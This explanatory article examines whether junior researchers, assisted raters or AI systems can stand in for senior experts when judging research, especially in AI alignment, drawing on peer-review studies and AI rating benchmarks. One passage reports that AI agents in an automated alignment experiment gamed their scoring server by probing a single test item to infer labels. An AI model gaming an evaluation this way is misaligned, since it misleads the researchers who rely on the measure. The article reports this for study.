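# Junior and AI-assisted raters as substitutes for senior experts in evaluating research

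## What a research rater does and why substitutes are sought

In research evaluation, people judge scientific work they did not produce. Journals and conferences evaluate papers before publishing them, and funders evaluate proposals before paying for them. The evaluators have traditionally been senior experts, meaning established researchers in the subfield. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, senior experts are few, and AI systems have begun to write research proposals and run experiments. This has raised the question of whether junior raters (students, recent graduates and early-career researchers with little or no reviewing record) could do some of the judging, with or without help from AI.

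### What a rater produces

A rater reads a piece of research and gives a score, a written critique, a verdict, or some combination of these. The critique gives reasons and points out faults, and the verdict is a choice, such as accepting a paper or preferring one proposal to another.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, collected ratings from ten safety researchers. They read AI-written proposals in groups of three and had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its problem and research question, on its approach, and overall. They also ranked the proposals within each group, wrote comments, and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. On the overall scale, a 1 meant work comparable to a typical language model's output, and a 5 meant work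 comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher.

Some raters split the score further. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated 951 critiques of arguments in AI safety, philosophy and politics. They scored centrality, which is how close a critique comes to the heart of the argument it attacks, separately from strength, which is how well the attack succeeds. One example is a mock proof that derives a moral duty from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique of this proof was that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave the critique full marks for centrality but almost none for strength, because a statement about what somebody believes is still purely factual. The AI model Claude Opus 4 scored its strength at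 0.9 out of 1 in a fluent, orderly analysis, which shows that a rating can be badly wrong even when its reasoning reads well.

### The roles in peer review

In peer review, several people share the judging. A reviewer reads the paper, writes a report and recommends an outcome. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to consider quality (whether the work is technically sound and its claims are supported), clarity, significance and originality. A reviewer can assess much of the quality from the paper itself, but significance is partly a forecast, because the guidelines ask whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them.

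At a conference, the decision on a paper falls first to an area chair, not to the reviewers. The area chair, also known as a meta-reviewer, weighs the reviews and writes a summary judgement called a meta-review. Each paper at ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions in computational linguistics, usually gets three reviews and one meta-review, according to the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024). Area chairs also sort the reviewers' complaints by importance. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) gives a possibly incorrect proof and an important missing baseline as examples of critical concerns, and a request for an irrelevant extra experiment as an example of one that authors may ignore. Senior area chairs compare decisions across papers and discuss them with the program chairs who run the conference. At a journal, an editor chooses the reviewers and makes the decision.

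It therefore matters which role a substitute fills. An area chair can discount one mistaken review out of three, but is much less likely to correct three reviews that make the same mistake. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that chairs rarely overrule a unanimous assessment.

### Alignment research and the three kinds of substitute

Alignment researchers test whether models are honest, look inside them for signs of deception, and develop training methods that make harmful behaviour less likely. They can seldom measure what they ultimately care about. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results imply about the system they are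 worried about. That judgement is often a fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree.

Too few people can make such judgements. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider what happens when only a small group of people can supervise an AI system well enough and the system produces work faster than they can read it.

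A senior expert can be replaced in three ways. The simplest is to have a junior judge alone. A junior can also judge with tools, such as a checklist or an AI-written critique, which makes the junior an assisted rater. Or an AI system can do the rating, with a junior checking it before anyone relies on it.

These arrangements fail in different ways, so good results from one are weak evidence about another. A junior working alone will mostly fail by missing problems they don't know to look for. An assisted junior may see more, but may also accept a false objection because it came from the tool. A junior who checks an AI rating has to find a reason to reject it, which is hard when the rating comes with a confident explanation like the one Claude Opus 4 gave about Aunt Dahlia.

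### Ratings as a reward in training

Ratings of research can do more than sort it. They can also train the AI system that wrote it, through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In one common version the model writes a group of answers to the same task. If their scores are r₁ to r_G, answer i receives the advantage

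(rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. A rater who marks every answer ten points too low does no harm under this formula, because the mean falls by the same ten points, but a slight preference for confident prose distorts the advantages in every group where the answers differ in confidence.

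Developers can often score work in mathematics and programming by checking an answer or running tests. A research plan "admits no verifiable answer" (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *PaperGym*), so somebody or something has to judge it. *PaperGym* uses a rubric, a list of marking criteria derived from the methods and experiments of a published paper.

Ye and Benton applied the idea to alignment research. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read research proposals from two fellowship programmes, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, and write a 1,000-word plan for the best initial experiment on each. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert and wrote a detailed report on each plan before scoring it. Training on those scores raised the average score by 18 points but took on the order of 100,000 graded plans, far more than a panel of senior experts could read. When Haiku 4.5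 graded its own plans with the same instructions, training recovered at most 39% of that gain before over-optimisation set in, meaning that further training against the flawed rating lowered true quality. The experiment models the problem well, though it measures true quality by the scores of another AI system, Opus 4.5.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubric grades as the reward for training a model to write research plans. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. When the experts marked plans against the rubric, they were lenient and tended to tick an item if the plan addressed it at all. That habit would let a few weak papers through peer review, but as a reward it would teach a model to mention every item and develop none of them. Bowkis and colleagues describe the general danger that a model that learns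 from human approval will keep the errors its reviewers do not notice.

### Research that a measured score can judge

Some projects do without a rater. The best-known example in alignment is *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, or how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Humans may face a similar problem in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

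The problem comes with its own yardstick, the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher's score is w, the strong model's score after training on correct answers is c, and its score after training with the weak teacher's help is s, then

performance gap recovered = (s − w) ÷ (c − w).

A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. A server scored each attempt, so no human had to grade the ideas. The copies reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

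The work still needed human judgement in places. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also gamed the measure. According to Wen and colleagues, some changed their answer to a single test item and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and had to recognise and disqualify them. Anthropic says that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because success had a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are less neat.

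*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a follow-up from August 2026, covered a wider range. It used public benchmarks to score fixes for ten faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods over many rounds and the humans could not. The paper limits its conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Somebody must still decide whether a benchmark captures the fault that matters, and many research proposals have no benchmark at all. Raters are needed for this remaining work, which includes much of what makes alignment research difficult.

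### What "a good rater" can mean

Studies that compare juniors or AI systems with experts often use the word "good" for four different abilities.

One of a rater's tasks is to write a useful review. Editors, meta-reviewers or authors usually judge this, and they look for reviews that are specific, fair and constructive. A review can have all these qualities and still reach the wrong verdict, for example because the reviewer missed a fatal flaw in the paper.

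Finding errors is a narrower skill than judging whether a paper is worth publishing. A methodical student may notice that a reported average is impossible given the data, yet be unable to make that broader judgment.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts. In 60% of its 92 pairs of proposals, the best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that an experienced researcher had preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would do so in 77% of pairs. Agreement is a convenient measure when nobody knows the right answer, but a rater can also agree with experts by sharing their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. A student in 1880 who endorsed every paper that assumed the aether would have agreed with senior experts but been wrong about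 the physics.

Finally, a good rater may be one who predicts which work will hold up when other teams repeat the experiment or try to build on the idea. This comes closest to what most people want from research evaluation. It is also slow to measure, so researchers often use citation counts instead, which measure influence and can be high for work that is popular but wrong.

A substitute may pass one of these tests and fail another, so a finding that juniors are "as good as experts" is of little use unless the ability is specified. Which ability matters depends on how the ratings will be used. A laboratory that wants a first screen for broken experiments needs error detection and can tolerate clumsy reviews. A laboratory that trains a model on ratings would prefer evidence of foresight but can usually collect only evidence of agreement.

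### Measuring a rater: a small example

Suppose an organiser gives a junior rater forty short reports of alignment experiments. The organiser knows that ten contain a serious flaw and the other thirty are sound. That knowledge is the criterion, the standard for checking the ratings. In other studies the criterion might be a later replication or the opinion of a panel of senior experts.

A junior rater checks forty reports, of which ten are flawed and thirty are sound, and flags seven of the flawed ones and five of the sound ones. The rater's sensitivity, the share of flawed reports that the rater flags, is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The specificity, the share of sound reports that the rater does not flag, is 25 out of 30, or about 83%. Both numbers are needed to judge a rater, because one who flags all forty reports has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

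Suppose three juniors with the same record each read every report, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, sensitivity rises to about 78% and specificity to about 93%, because two of the three are fairly unlikely to make a mistake on the same report. But if all three took the same course, and it never taught them to check whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data, they all miss the same three flawed reports. The majority's sensitivity then stays at 70%, and adding thirty more graduates of the course would not raise it.

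A shared error is a mistake that several raters all make, so averaging their ratings does not remove it. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors among human reviewers, who share biases, and among AI agents with the same weights and training data. Tools can also cause them. Three juniors from different backgrounds who read the same AI-written critique may all overlook whatever it left out.

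## Finding out whether seniority predicts good reviewing

Journals and conferences keep records of who reviewed which paper, and some also grade the reviews, so researchers can test whether senior people review better. They have done this since the 1980s, mostly in medicine, where the standards for a sound study are more settled than in alignment research. They have usually found that seniority predicts very little, and that the small differences that do appear more often favour younger reviewers.

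### Editors' grades at medical journals

The most detailed of these studies comes from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors grade every review from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 is unsatisfactory, a 3 is satisfactory, and a 5 means the review would be hard to improve. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 of the journal's reviewers about their careers and compared their answers with the grades of the 2,856 reviews they wrote over four years.

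The study tested whether a reviewer's background could separate acceptable reviews (3 or higher) from unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) from satisfactory ones, using a model for each comparison that included all the background variables. Neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal predicted either outcome. Reviewers in university-run hospitals did somewhat better on both. Experience of judging grant applications was associated with acceptable reviews, and editorial board membership with excellent ones.

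Even with all these variables, the models did barely better than chance, with areas under the curve of 0.52 and 0.53. The area under the curve is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen acceptable review a better forecast than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5, so an editor who used the first model to choose between two such reviews would pick the acceptable one about 52 times in 100.

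The paper is inconsistent about whether youth predicts good reviewing after adjustment for other variables. Before adjustment, reviewers with no more than ten years' experience since training had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. This is a small advantage. If older reviewers wrote acceptable reviews 93% of the time, younger ones would do so about 96% of the time. The abstract lists youth as a significant predictor in the adjusted model too, but the results section does not, and it reports that no experience or training variable predicted quality beyond the few already mentioned. It is safer to conclude that younger reviewers had a slight advantage before adjustment and perhaps none after it.

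Even the younger respondents in this study were qualified doctors, and the respondents as a whole had finished their residency almost 16 years earlier on average. The results are therefore evidence about whether an early-career specialist can replace a professor, but little evidence about whether a master's student can.

Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies. Stossel (1985) found that high-status reviewers at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* wrote the lowest proportion of good reviews and most often refused to review. Evans and colleagues (1993) studied 201 reviewers and found that those under 40 and those at top institutions did better. Reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they met both conditions, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper, compared with 7% if they met none of the four conditions. Only 4% of the reviewers,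 about eight people, met all four.

At the *BMJ*, Black and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers under 40 and reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Kliewer and colleagues (2005) found that the grades reviewers received at a radiology journal fell with age, most steeply at 60, but had no significant link with academic rank or years of reviewing. Together, the studies offer weak evidence that older reviewers write worse reviews and almost none that higher-ranking reviewers write better ones.

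### Reviewers whose grades fall over time

Comparing older people with younger ones can mislead, because the two groups trained in different decades. Callaham and the statistician Charles McCulloch avoided this problem by following the same reviewers over time. They used nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 people wrote for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 1994 and 2008. Davis (2011) reports in *That Certain Age* that 92% of the reviewers got worse. Their grades fell by about 0.04 points a year on the five-point scale. The journal's average stayed level only because new reviewers arrived with higher grades than those who left.

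The decline was slow, at 0.04 points a year. Raloff reports in *Peer review* that Callaham estimated an editor would notice a change of roughly half a point. At that rate, a reviewer would take more than twelve years to decline that much, although the worst 3% would take five.

Callaham and McCulloch suggested that reviewers' mental abilities may decline with age, or that reviewers may lose motivation as their careers bring them more rewarding things to do. Davis finds the second explanation more convincing. It also fits the timescale better, since someone who began reviewing at 35 would have been only 49 when the study ended. Part of the decline may be a statistical artefact. The journal gives more work to people who review well, and some of them will have started well by luck, so their later grades would drop even if their ability never changed. But luck would explain an early drop better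 than a steady one.

EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011), a notice for science editors, advised them to track each reviewer's grades and send papers to the best performers. Callaham and Tercier had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier, because editors could not predict from a reviewer's CV how good the next review would be.

### Students and faculty at computer science conferences

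Machine-learning conferences are closer to alignment research than emergency medicine is, and they already rely heavily on students. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian et al., 2017) analysed 13,674 reviews from the conference now called NeurIPS. Senior researchers such as faculty wrote 6,335 of them, junior researchers such as postdocs wrote 3,938, and PhD students wrote 3,354. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity.

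The three ranks gave almost the same average scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was about 0.07 standard deviations, with seniors giving the lower scores. The organisers had planned to send each paper to a mix of invited and volunteer reviewers, so students probably did not see much weaker papers. However, seniors rated their own confidence about 0.36 standard deviations higher than students did.

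These average scores don't show whether anyone's review was good. The 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) collected better evidence. Its meta-reviewers graded each review as 1 (below expectations), 2 (meeting them) or 3 (exceeding them), without knowing how the conference had recruited the reviewer. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares two groups in the ordinary reviewer pool. "Curated" reviewers, whom the organisers had invited and who were more senior on average, received a mean grade of 2.11, compared with 2.02 for "self-nominated" reviewers, who were mostly early in their careers.

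Senior reviewers had a small advantage here, unlike in the medical studies. But the organisers had invited some of the curated group because they had reviewed well at NeurIPS the year before or a meta-reviewer had recommended them. The difference may therefore come from choosing good reviewers rather than senior ones. A small group of novices whom the organisers had selected and mentored scored higher than either group.

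The 2025 Mining Software Repositories (MSR) conference, a software engineering conference, assigned most papers to two regular committee members and one junior member, usually a PhD student. In *Blended PC Peer Review Model*, Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues (2025) asked authors to grade the reviews they received without telling them which one came from the junior member. Authors rated 70% of 43 junior reviews as good or better, compared with 59% of 65 regular reviews.

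These samples are too small to show that the juniors were better. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the regular members to 30 points in favour of the juniors. Only 18% of authors answered the survey. The juniors also had an easier job, because each reviewed one paper on a subject they knew, while regular members reviewed two to four.

The MSR organisers had to bring in a fourth reviewer on three papers because the two regular members disagreed and the junior was not confident enough to take a side. The authors' grades could not reveal this weakness. These juniors were experts on the papers' topics and later guided the authors through their revisions. They could apparently assess the work in detail but were reluctant to give a verdict, which is a serious limitation if an organiser wants a substitute rater to produce a score.

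### Whether junior reviewers are harsher

Shah and colleagues found little support in their data for many researchers' belief that juniors are the harshest reviewers, a belief they illustrate with one writer's warning that "young faculty are merciless!" Volunteer reviewers, most of whom were PhD students, scored papers slightly lower for clarity than invited reviewers did. But when Shah and colleagues compared students directly with postdocs and faculty, the difference in clarity scores was not significant.

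Stelmakh and colleagues report that the early-career group at ICML 2020 was more lenient, giving papers an average of 3.35 out of 6, compared with 3.21 from the curated group. At MSR, the juniors averaged 2.18 and the regular members 2.26, a difference that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues do not consider substantial.

Psychology students were lenient too. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked 113 students and 687 academics to rate the abstract of an experiment on test anxiety from 1 to 7. When the abstract was presented as a master's thesis, students gave it 4.42 on average and academics 3.96. The comparison is exploratory because the researchers had hoped for 264 students and recruited many of the 113 through social media.

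The same study shows that students can easily seem to think like experts. Participants rated the importance of 29 features of a manuscript, such as an appropriate design or a large sample, and the average ratings of students and academics correlated at above 0.96. But Augusteijn and colleagues had asked the students what their supervisors look for, so the result shows mainly that students know the official criteria. Applying them is harder. Of the 393 participants whose abstract contained a deliberate statistical error, only three pointed it out. The correlation also hides disagreements between individuals, because it compares group averages. For example, some participants praised the writing of the abstract and others called it very bad.

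The best support for the idea that inexperienced reviewers are harsh comes from finance. In *On the determinants of journal rejection rates*, Hrazdil, Král and colleagues (2026) studied referees for the *Journal of Financial Economics* between 1994 and 2020. Referees who had written more reports for the journal recommended acceptance more often. None of the 472 referees who wrote only one report recommended acceptance. At the average referee's rate of just under 7%, about 31 of them would have done so.

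Experience with this journal seems to matter more than seniority in general. Referees who were within seven years of their doctorate at the end of the study accepted papers less often. This difference largely disappeared once Hrazdil and colleagues accounted for the number of reports and other characteristics, though a referee's average age still had some effect. The data contain only each referee's totals and no information about the quality of the papers. Editors may have sent their most promising submissions to referees they knew well and weaker ones to people they used once, in which case the one-time referees could have been right to reject every paper.

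So there is no general rule that juniors are harsher, and in machine learning and psychology the evidence slightly suggests they are more lenient. How much harshness matters depends on how an organiser uses the ratings. If a paper needs to reach a fixed score, a harsh rater can make it fall short. In reinforcement learning with group-relative scores, a constant penalty does no harm unless a harsh junior scores some of the answers in a group and a generous senior scores the rest.

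### What a good grade measures

None of these studies shows that juniors judge research as well as seniors do. The editors in the medical studies graded reviews when they decided on each paper, before anyone could know whether the reviewer's verdict was right, so a detailed, courteous and helpful review could earn a 5 even if it recommended publishing a study that was later discredited. A reader who commented on Davis's article gave the opposite example of a brilliant senior researcher who correctly sees at a glance that a paper is worthless and gets a poor grade for saying so in one line. Davis replied that helping authors and editors is a legitimate measure of quality, and that nobody can grade verdicts without some outside standard of what a paper is worth. That is a fair defence of the journal's practice, but the accuracy of the verdicts remains untested.

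Grades may largely reflect diligence. Senior researchers have more demands on their time, which would explain both why Stossel's high-status reviewers refused so often and why the grades of Callaham's reviewers declined. The ICML results also fit this explanation. The early-career reviewers were more punctual, but they wrote shorter reviews than the curated group and were less likely to update them after the authors replied (34% against 47%). The more senior group thus did more of the work that a meta-reviewer would see, and it received higher grades. However, Black and colleagues found that the time *BMJ* reviewers said they had spent did not predict their grades, which is evidence against the diligence explanation.

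If younger reviewers do better mainly because they are more diligent, their advantage could disappear under different working conditions. The ten safety researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* had a fixed 90 minutes. A busy professor in such a session cannot postpone the work or rush it between meetings, so a laboratory that pays senior researchers for fixed sessions may get better work from them than journals do.

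Another difficulty is that journals do not pick reviewers at random. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* stops using people who regularly write unsatisfactory reviews, and only 7% of the reviews that Callaham and Tercier analysed were unsatisfactory. None of the reviewers was new to the journal. A trait that matters a great deal in the whole population can still predict little among people who have already been screened, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

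Suppose experience and reviewing ability have a correlation of r among everyone who might review, from first-year students to professors. A journal accepts only people with a fair amount of experience, so experience varies less among its reviewers. If u is the standard deviation of experience among the reviewers divided by the standard deviation in the whole population, then the correlation that a researcher would see at the journal is

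ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the true correlation were 0.5 and the range of experience were 40% as wide, the journal's data would show a correlation of only about 0.23. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and a filter based on experience alone. *Annals* also filtered on review quality, which leaves less variation in quality for experience to explain.

Selection can also make juniors look better than they typically are. If an editor invites professors by reputation but invites students only after seeing impressive work from them, the students in the pool will be exceptional. MSR accepted 110 of its 248 applicants and gave priority to people near the end of their PhDs. A laboratory can select its juniors too, so this is not an argument against using them, but the results for selected juniors are little evidence of how well the rejected applicants would have reviewed.

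### If seniors were better at judging significance

Experienced reviewers may have an advantage that editors do not grade. Reisz (2010), in *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, quotes a former editor of the *Journal of Endocrinology* who found that new reviewers sometimes gave more detailed feedback, while experienced ones "focus on the bigger picture". If so, seniors might be better at judging which work will matter, and the studies so far could easily have missed this advantage.

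Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer each read the same 100 papers, of which 20 will turn out to be important, and each recommends 20. The senior's choices include 12 of the important papers and the junior's include six. Random choice would find four on average. The senior is far better at recognising important papers, but because both recommended the same number, their average scores could be identical, as those of faculty and students nearly were at NIPS 2016. If both write careful reports, editors will give them the same grades. If the senior is busy and writes less, the junior will get the higher grade, as juniors did at several medical journals.

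The existing records would look much the same if seniors had no such advantage, so they are very weak evidence either way. They do count against a large senior advantage in writing useful reviews, at least among reviewers whom journals and conferences have already selected.

The NIPS data contain one possible clue, because reviewers gave a separate score for potential impact. If seniors judged impact more accurately, two seniors should agree more often than two juniors about which of two papers will have more impact. Shah and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between invited reviewers, who were mostly senior, and volunteers, who were mostly students. But they had only 37 usable comparisons from the volunteers, against 276 from the invited reviewers. Even greater agreement among seniors would not have shown that they were more accurate, because they might share the same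 wrong ideas about what is important.

A proper test would compare each reviewer's scores with what later happened to the papers, including the rejected ones. Such a test matters more for alignment than for emergency medicine. Reviewers can check much of a clinical trial against established standards, which a conscientious junior can learn. But reviewing an alignment proposal often means judging whether an experiment on today's models will reveal anything about more capable ones, and nobody has used editors' grades to test that kind of judgement.

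## Deciding which judgements in alignment research need a senior researcher

Peer-review records cannot settle whether senior researchers are better at the harder judgements in alignment. Another approach is to identify the conditions under which experience improves judgement, and then ask which alignment judgements meet them. Alignment is a difficult case because its researchers have not agreed on methods or on what would count as success.

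### Seniority in a pre-paradigmatic field

Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, an idea that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes a paradigm as an achievement so convincing that researchers in a field adopt it as their model. It gives them shared problems, methods and standards for a good solution. Until a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about its fundamentals. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton, when several schools had their own theories. Each school stressed the observations its theory explained best, and writers on optics had to build the subject from its foundations.

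Seniority is weaker evidence of good judgement in a field where schools disagree about foundations, because a researcher can become senior by impressing one school with work that another considers worthless. A senior chemist, by contrast, has spent decades on problems whose answers other chemists could check.

Alignment researchers disagree about the value of conceptual research, which includes threat models and overall safety strategies that nobody can yet test by experiment. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that, in his experience, some people think this is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. Two senior researchers from opposite camps could give the same proposal a 5 and a 1, and their experience would not help an organiser decide which score to use.

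Standards are more settled in some alignment work than in others. For example, a researcher who trains a model and measures how often it lies uses the same programming and statistics as the rest of machine learning, where standards are fairly settled. It is therefore more useful to ask which judgements need a senior researcher than whether the whole field does.

### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

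*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a way to sort these judgements. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in professional judgement, while Klein had studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can see go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

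Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues they relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible, so more experience would not have helped.

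People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

They also conclude that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They also find that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An organiser choosing raters should therefore not assume that a senior researcher who is excellent at designing experiments can also tell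 which research agenda will matter, however certain that researcher sounds.

### Applying the conditions to alignment

Checking code meets both conditions well. Programs behave regularly, and a failed test or a crash reveals a mistake within minutes. A junior can get this feedback thousands of times before finishing a degree. The exception is a bug that makes the results look better, because nobody has an obvious reason to look for it.

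Statistics has regular rules but poor feedback. A researcher who runs too small an experiment usually gets a result anyway, and may never learn that it was a fluke. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would use in realistic studies. The experts knew the relevant rules, but their intuitive answers were poor. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that researchers calculate sample sizes and ignore their intuitions. A junior who does the calculation should therefore choose a better sample size than a professor who relies on intuition. This fits Augusteijn and colleagues' finding that students and academics alike almost never pointed out a deliberately inserted statistical error.

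Predicting whether a training method will work falls somewhere in the middle. The answer may arrive within days, which gives an active researcher plenty of practice. But new models keep replacing old ones, so a lesson that a senior researcher learned on a much weaker model may no longer hold.

It is harder to judge what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about a far more capable system. No such system exists yet, so nobody has had feedback on these predictions. Researchers can learn whether a test predicted a model's behaviour after its release, but they must guess whether the test will also work for later models.

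Judgements of importance can influence the evidence used to check them. When a respected researcher calls a direction promising, students join it, funders pay for it and citations follow, which makes the researcher look right whether or not the work makes AI any safer.

### The case for senior researchers

People who think seniors have an advantage often call it research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher through decisions with no obvious right answer. It distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

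One argument for using senior researchers is that taste may be tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot easily put into words. The nurses show that such knowledge can be real and valuable. A senior who feels uneasy about an experiment may be recognising a pattern from earlier projects that a checklist would not contain. Still, researchers turned the nurses' cues into a training programme for new nurses, so tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words and taught.

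Senior researchers also remember which projects failed. Researchers seldom publish abandoned projects, so a junior who has read every relevant paper may still not know that two groups tried an idea and gave up. When Baig and colleagues analysed discussions between pairs of safety researchers who had rated the same proposals, they attributed 9% of the disagreements to one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work. Such gaps in knowledge could be more common than that, because two researchers who were both unaware of the earlier work would not have disagreed about it. But 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and careful juniors could avoid that mistake as well as anyone.

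The third advantage is a sense of which experiments will be informative. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight machine-learning problems with measurable results. They recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. Each expert proposed experiments and an AI coding agent carried them out, so programming skill mattered little. In the best human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in this way.

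This is good evidence that experimental judgement exists and saves effort, but weaker evidence that it requires seniority. The study did not compare the experts with juniors, and a supervisor could teach the habit of measuring variation in an afternoon. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had no research career but used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

These problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two AI models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. *TasteVal* does not test the choice of a problem. Companies seem to leave that choice to people. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no evidence that four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make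 budget decisions. But the companies could be right to leave the choice to people even if their senior staff are not especially good at it.

### The case against senior researchers

Alignment has had little time to produce experts of the kind Kahneman and Klein describe. Strong chess players need about a decade of serious play to build their memory of patterns, and they learn the result of every game. The ten researchers whom Baig and colleagues chose for their experience had worked in AI safety for between six months and four years. Someone who finishes three projects a year has seen only twelve outcomes after four years. Many of those outcomes will be benchmark scores, which don't show whether the project was worth doing.

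Another problem is that senior researchers can be loyal to a school of thought. Decisive experiments eventually expose people with poor judgement, but in a field without such experiments, these people can keep their reputations, rise to senior positions and hire others who think as they do. Seniority could then reflect agreement with whoever was influential ten years ago. Using junior raters doesn't easily solve this, because juniors often learn their views from the same seniors. A student from a rival group might be more useful than the seniors or their juniors.

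Experts may be unable to settle some disagreements. Baig and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements they studied to differences in how researchers valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty. A further 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experience could in principle improve those expectations, but it doesn't determine how much novelty a laboratory should give up for a better chance of success.

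Researchers who measure taste also have to decide what counts as a right answer. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well AI agents predict the problems and methods that a research community later chooses, and cautions that a close match does not imply high quality.

### Forecasts of research results

A more direct test would be to have senior and junior researchers predict results they have not seen. No published study seems to have done this for alignment research. The closest comparison comes from social science. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students.

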